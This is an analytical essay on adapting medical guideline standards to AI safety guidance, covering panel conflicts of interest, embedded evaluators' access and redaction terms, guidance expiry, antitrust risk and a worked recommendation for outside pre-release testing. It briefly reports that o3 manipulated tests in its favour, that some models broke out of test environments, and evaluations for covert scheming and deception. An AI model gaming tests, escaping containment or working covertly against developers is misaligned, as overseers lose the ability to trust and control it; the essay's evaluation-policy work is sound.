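The companies have 59 days from the December meeting to the January deadline. The EU chapter took about nine months and three rounds of comments, and its chairs still found the time short. The published commitments for January don't include a consultation or a draft for outsiders to read. They require the companies to announce a roadmap but not to publish the standards.

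## What standards AI safety guidance would need for developers to trust it

A panel writing guidance for AI developers could copy some of the Institute of Medicine's standards almost word for word. Others rely on conditions that are common in medicine but rare in AI safety, such as published trials, experts independent of the companies concerned, and treatments that stay the same long enough to study.

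| Standard | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Unchanged | A producer can name its funders, members and methods without revealing anything about a model |
| 2. Conflict of interest | Needs altering | AI developers employ or fund many of the experts and would also have to follow the advice |
| 3. Panel composition | Needs altering | The people at risk are the general public, and no group has a patient's experience of the harm |
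| 4. Systematic reviews | Fails in part | Readers cannot repeat a review of evidence that companies keep confidential |
| 5. Evidence and strength | Needs altering | The companies that follow the advice are not the people who would bear most of the harm |
| 6. Wording | Unchanged | An auditor can check a precise instruction to a company as easily as one to a doctor |
| 7. External review | Needs altering | The comment log should be public, but some comments will contain dangerous or confidential details |
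| 8. Updating | Needs altering | The three dates transfer, but a review every few years is far too slow |

The fifth standard would need to change for AI. Under GRADE, a recommendation is strong if nearly all informed patients would accept it, because patients live with the result. An AI developer pays for the safety measures it adopts, but most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no connection to the company. A panel that asked what nearly all informed companies would choose would let those companies decide how much risk everyone else should bear. The panel should instead ask what nearly all informed members of the public would choose, taking into account what they would lose if useful models came out later.

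Members of the public with relevant experience could take the panel seats that the third standard reserves for patients. A hospital's head of IT who has dealt with a cyberattack could tell the panel what an AI-assisted one would disrupt, and the owner of a small business built on a company's model could explain how a delayed release would hurt the business.

### Ties to companies, donors and colleagues

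Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an outside evaluator needs. Independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A guidance panel could apply the same test to its chair and voting members. This would exclude many of the best-informed people, such as researchers with shares in an AI developer, who could gain or lose a lot of money from a rule about when companies may release models.

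The companies' critics have interests too. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But it still has to raise money, and it sought donations of around $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026 (METR, 2025). An organisation that raises money to study whether people could lose control of AI has some reason to keep finding the question important. This doesn't prove bias, but panel members should declare such funding as well as company money.

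Evaluators have a more direct interest when a panel considers whether companies should use outside evaluators, as gastroenterologists do when a panel considers colonoscopy. Evaluators should explain to the panel how testing works but not vote.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is fair, although accountancy is a much larger profession and can more easily find a replacement. A guidance panel needs only a few specialists in AI testing, so it can recruit most of its voters from people without these ties, in fields such as statistics, computer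 security and accident investigation.

### Draft rules for a panel of 15

If the Institute's rules were adapted to AI, they might allow at most seven members of a 15-person panel to have pay or equity from an AI developer. The chair would have no such ties, company experts would advise but not vote, and the producer would publish a comment log and an expiry date. These rules can each fail in difficult cases, even though they seem sensible.

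| Draft rule | Case that defeats it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| At most 7 of 15 members have developer pay or equity | The seven vote together and block every recommendation that needs a two-thirds majority | These members discuss but do not vote, and the producer aims for at least 11 voters |
| The chair has no conflict | The chair sold a developer's shares last month and joins the company next month | No pay or equity for two years before, and no job with a developer for a year after |
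| Company experts advise without a vote | All the advisers work for one company, and its method becomes the standard | Advisers come from at least three developers, submit claims in writing and leave before the panel decides |
| The producer publishes a comment log | A comment explains how to get round a safeguard | The log gives the gist and the response, and a reviewer outside the panel confirms that the summary is fair |
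| The guidance expires after a set number of months | Drafting takes longer than that | Months run from the last evidence search, and the producer updates technical details separately |

The first rule is the weakest. On a panel of 15, a two-thirds majority is ten votes, so seven members with ties can block a recommendation that the other eight support. If a simple majority of eight votes is enough, the seven need to persuade only one colleague to pass something they want. If three of the eight members without ties miss a meeting, the seven with ties are a majority of the 12 people present.

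Taking the vote away from the seven solves this but leaves only eight voters. If two are absent, four people could pass a recommendation for the whole industry by a two-thirds majority. The producer should therefore treat seven non-voting members as an upper limit and aim for about four. That would leave 11 voters, and a recommendation would need eight votes at a full meeting.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols for outside assessors, similar to the waiting period for the chair. The choice of two years is a judgement, and a panel that cannot find a chair might accept one year. It should not waive the rule for a famous candidate, since defenders of the kidney anaemia guideline could also have pointed to its authors' expertise.

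### Who could staff and pay for the panel

Governments employ some of the people a panel would need. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) includes nine countries and the European Union, and in July 2026 it published a best-practice document on outside evaluators. Its members could provide two or three voting panelists from their staff who know how to test models and own no shares in the companies. But governments have their own interests, and the dismissal of the US vaccine committee shows how quickly a government can replace a panel it dislikes, so no single government should appoint a majority of the panel.

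The panel would be expensive by medical standards but cheap for the AI industry. If each of the 15 members worked 30 days a year at $1,500 a day, their pay would come to $675,000. Four full-time reviewers and methodologists at $250,000 each would add $1 million. The total, about $1.7 million a year before overheads, is roughly a third of what METR wanted for one line of work.

AI developers could easily pay this, but the second standard requires them to have no role in the guidance they fund. Under a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, frontier AI companies would pool money in a common AI Assessment Fund to pay for independent tests, on the grounds that philanthropy is unpredictable and insufficient. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would help start the fund. The same arrangement could finance a guidance panel if companies committed the money for several years and could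 not withdraw it after an unwelcome recommendation. An independent board would have to choose the panel, because an industry body that controlled both the money and the appointments would have the same conflict of interest as its members.

### Reviewing confidential evidence

Some of the most useful evidence about AI safety is in company records. Anthropic argues that publishing everything could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets such as how much computing power it uses. Its solution is to show the material to outsiders, who publish reasoned conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and OpenAI announced pilots with four outside organisations in November.

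These arrangements differ widely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment. Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will look for signs that OpenAI's models work covertly against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces many of Apollo's terms.

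| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Company's control over the report | Can require redactions | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; Transluce publishes nothing about internal-only models |
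| What the evaluator can reveal about these limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the effect |

OpenAI's fourth partner, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A panel would want even a rejected offer declared, because an assessor that might later sell itself to a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

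The terms also affect what evaluators can learn from staff. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Assessors must also tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious worry might well stay silent as a result. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. In defence of these terms, casual remarks can be wrong, and OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

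METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how redaction limits what readers can check. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks there, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly but explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, but readers have to take the most important part of the argument on trust.

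They are still better off than with only the company's own account. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator with access to both versions could correct the impression without publishing the underlying data.

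A guidance panel could use a similar method to replace the part of the fourth standard that fails. A small review team with no company ties would examine the confidential evidence, and the panel would see only its summary. METR already has the procedures to protect such material. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted, researchers refer to unreleased models by code names. The review team would then publish:

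- a list of the evidence it saw, marking what it could not describe, as METR did in November;
- the requests that companies refused, as Transluce plans to do;
- two certainty ratings for each recommendation, one from public evidence alone and one from everything.

The separate ratings for the public evidence and the full evidence matter most. If the public evidence is rated very low and the full evidence is rated low, a reader who distrusts the review team can use the lower rating. The list of refusals protects against a form of publication bias, since a company could otherwise hand over ten tests that made it look careful and withhold two that did not. To make such selection harder, the team should ask for every test of a given kind run within fixed dates.

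METR has also shown how to record changes. When METR (2026) revised its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published both versions with an appendix on the differences. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the reviewers saw five passages that were left out of the public report, read a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. This is close to the written record that the seventh standard requires, though it covers only one reviewer's exchange with one company.

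Companies also want time to act on what evaluators find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it needs a fixed end, or the company could postpone an embarrassing report until nobody cared about the model.

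### Guidance that expires in months

Evidence about one model may not apply to its successor, much as a trial of one drug may not apply to another in the same class. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of capability tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that pace continued, guidance that once stayed useful for a year would be out of date in about six months.

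The EU's safety chapter took about nine months to draft, so if a six-month limit ran from the evidence search, a document like it would expire before anyone could use it. NIST avoids this problem in its proposed standard on testing AI by leaving out specific methods, because they are changing so fast. A general framework lasts longer, but an auditor can check very little in it.

The panel can avoid this problem by separating its advice into two parts. A recommendation that companies test for some danger might expire after 12 months, and a technical annex listing suitable tests after six. The panel would send the recommendation out for full public review and update the annex after a shorter consultation. Either part would expire early if a serious incident or a new kind of model undermined it.

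### A worked recommendation on outside testing

The panel asks whether an outside evaluator should test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. In PICO terms, the population is frontier models that a company plans to release. The intervention is outside testing in addition to the company's own, and the comparison is the company's own testing alone. The outcomes are dangers the company missed, changes to the model or its safeguards, serious harm after release, and delays or leaks caused by the outside testing.

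Outside testing is feasible. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had examined early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of subjects including deception, laboratory planning and cyberattack. The practice continued in 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* covered deception and sabotage in the same model.

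METR found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, which a company would want to know. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test o3 than earlier models and thought more effort would have produced higher scores on capability tests. A rushed test can therefore understate how dangerous a model is.

Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with the company they review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This disagreement is useful evidence of independence, although it comes from a review of a risk report rather than a test before release.

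None of this evidence shows what would have happened without outside testing. Nobody randomly assigned some models to outside testing and others to company testing alone, and the companies that volunteer may already be more careful. GRADE starts observational evidence at low certainty, and several of its reasons for rating evidence down further apply here.

| Outcome | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Certainty |
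|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find or judge something differently | Individual reports, including the tests of o3 and the disagreement over the warning threshold | Low |
| The company changes the model or its safeguards | No comparison with models that only the company tested | Very low |
| Less serious harm after release | No comparison, and serious harms are rare | Very low |
| Delay and leaks | OpenAI has repeated the practice over several generations of models, which suggests bearable costs | Low |

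The overall certainty of the evidence is rated very low because reducing serious harm is critical to the decision. At that level, GRADE would normally allow only a conditional recommendation. The best argument for a strong recommendation is that the panel would have little to regret if outside tests turned out to be useless.

Invented figures help to test that claim. Suppose a test costs $2 million, a delayed release costs the company $100 million, and a serious accident would cost the public $10 billion. Testing would be worth its $102 million cost per release if it prevented one such accident in about every 98 releases. If outsiders worked alongside the company's own testers and caused no delay, preventing one accident in every 5,000 releases would be enough. The case for testing therefore depends much more on avoiding delay than on reducing the evaluator's fee, which is a good reason to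 give evaluators early versions of the model.

False reassurance is the most serious harm on the other side. A company might relax its own safeguards because an outsider found nothing, and METR itself warns that testing capabilities before release is not enough to manage risk. The recommendation has to say so. With that warning, and with testing that starts early, nearly all informed members of the public would probably want an outside test. The panel could reasonably write:

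*We recommend that a developer have an outside evaluator test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release (strong recommendation, very low certainty). The tests should cover cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and acting without human control. The evaluator should own no equity in the developer and choose its own tests. It should receive the version intended for release and, where one exists, an earlier version. By the day of release, it should publish how long it had, what access it requested and did not get, and whether it considers the testing adequate. Finding no danger does not show that a model is safe. Evidence search: December 2026. Expires: December 2027.*

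*A frontier model is one that scores higher than any model the developer has already had tested, on any dangerous-capability test in its safety framework.*

An auditor could check all of this from contracts, dates and the evaluator's statement. By contrast, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum describes practices for outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets a company decide that an assessment is not appropriate in its case. Under the worked version, a developer could still avoid the definition by dropping a test from its framework, so the auditor would have to compare the framework with earlier editions.

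The recommendation requires the evaluator to state whether it had enough time, which puts pressure on the company to provide it. This would have made METR's complaint about o3 a routine part of the release. The recommendation does not set a minimum number of days because the panel would have to invent one.

Testing at release may also be too late, because a model can break out of its test environment before any customer uses it, as several have done. The panel should therefore consider testing before internal use as a separate question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Public evidence on such testing will stay thin while evaluators such as Transluce are not allowed to publish results on internal-only models.

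### What rival companies may agree on

AI developers have a recent reason to worry that agreeing with each other could get them sued, a worry clinical panels seldom have, despite the Lyme disease investigation. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development.

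*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and that leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but they object to what they call substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", which they argue reduces the value of their subscriptions.

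The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare suggests that fear of this law may explain why a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that Anthropic has also said clearer law would help determine whether AI developers can collaborate on safety standards. If the law discourages companies from sharing evidence on unreleased models, a guidance panel would have less of the evidence it needs most.

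The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed an exemption from antitrust law but saw value in guidance from the authorities. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

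The companies' request for an exemption has also met suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and an exemption at once. The suspicion is reasonable, because Google can easily afford a $2 million test, but the cost could stop a small company from releasing a model. The worked recommendation limits this problem by covering only frontier models, and the pooled fund could pay for small companies' tests.

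A narrower Senate bill, introduced on 23 July 2026, would give companies an affirmative defence, a legal argument they could raise if sued, when they had collaborated in good faith only to deal with a covered AI security risk. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill because antitrust uncertainty may deter legitimate cooperation. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) emphasises foreign attempts to copy American models, so a guidance panel would need to know whether the definition of a covered risk included testing before release.

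The panel can lower its legal risk without waiting for Congress, and the rules against conflicts of interest already provide much of that protection. If company employees cannot vote, the recommendation is the advice of an independent body and not an agreement between rivals. Each company should decide alone whether to follow it and should not announce its decision jointly with others. Confidential information should go to the review team and never to a competitor's adviser. The panel should also avoid recommending release dates, prices or an industry-wide pause.

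A producer could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Subscribers could still sue, as they did in September. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes like these leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complains that the authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, without replacing them. The authorities are now working on new ones.

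### Do developers care how guidance was made?

The history of outside testing suggests that companies can adopt a practice without trustworthy guidance. OpenAI let outsiders test GPT-4, years before anyone published rules for embedded evaluators. When critics attacked its November pilots, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations existed yet and that it would share what it learned to help establish best practices.

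Engineers have good reasons to trust results and usable tools more than procedure. An engineer who doubts a test can run it on a model and see whether it finds anything, but a doctor cannot rerun a trial on the next patient. METR released Hawk, its software for running tests on a very large scale, and at least one government unit has used it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A panel that published a perfect comment log but no working tests would probably have little influence on engineering teams.

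But developers cannot check all guidance against results. An engineer can check whether a test detects a model's ability to plan a cyberattack, but no company will see enough catastrophes to measure whether outside testing makes them less likely. Advice on such questions depends on judgement, and a company has reason to ask whether that judgement came from a rival or a committed critic. How the guidance was written may also matter more to the people who approve the budget, because a board member or insurer who cannot run the test is in much the same position as the family doctor who will not reread the Lyme disease trials.

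Some evaluators have already adopted a process standard. Transluce will document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. AEF-1 resembles the clinical standards on transparency and conflicts of interest, but it covers evaluations, not the writing of guidance. A guidance panel could require that any evaluation it relies on meet AEF-1, much as the Institute requires guideline panels to use reviews that meet its companion standards.

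Adoption records show little about why companies follow guidance. A company may bring in evaluators because it trusts them, because it signed the White House accord, or because an incident embarrassed it. An experiment would be more informative. A guidance producer could send several hundred engineers the same recommendation in four versions, with or without an explanation of the panel's independence and with or without working test software, and count how many ran the test within a month. If the software made a large difference and the explanation made none, the producer should spend more of its budget on tools and write the explanation of its process for boards, insurers and regulators.
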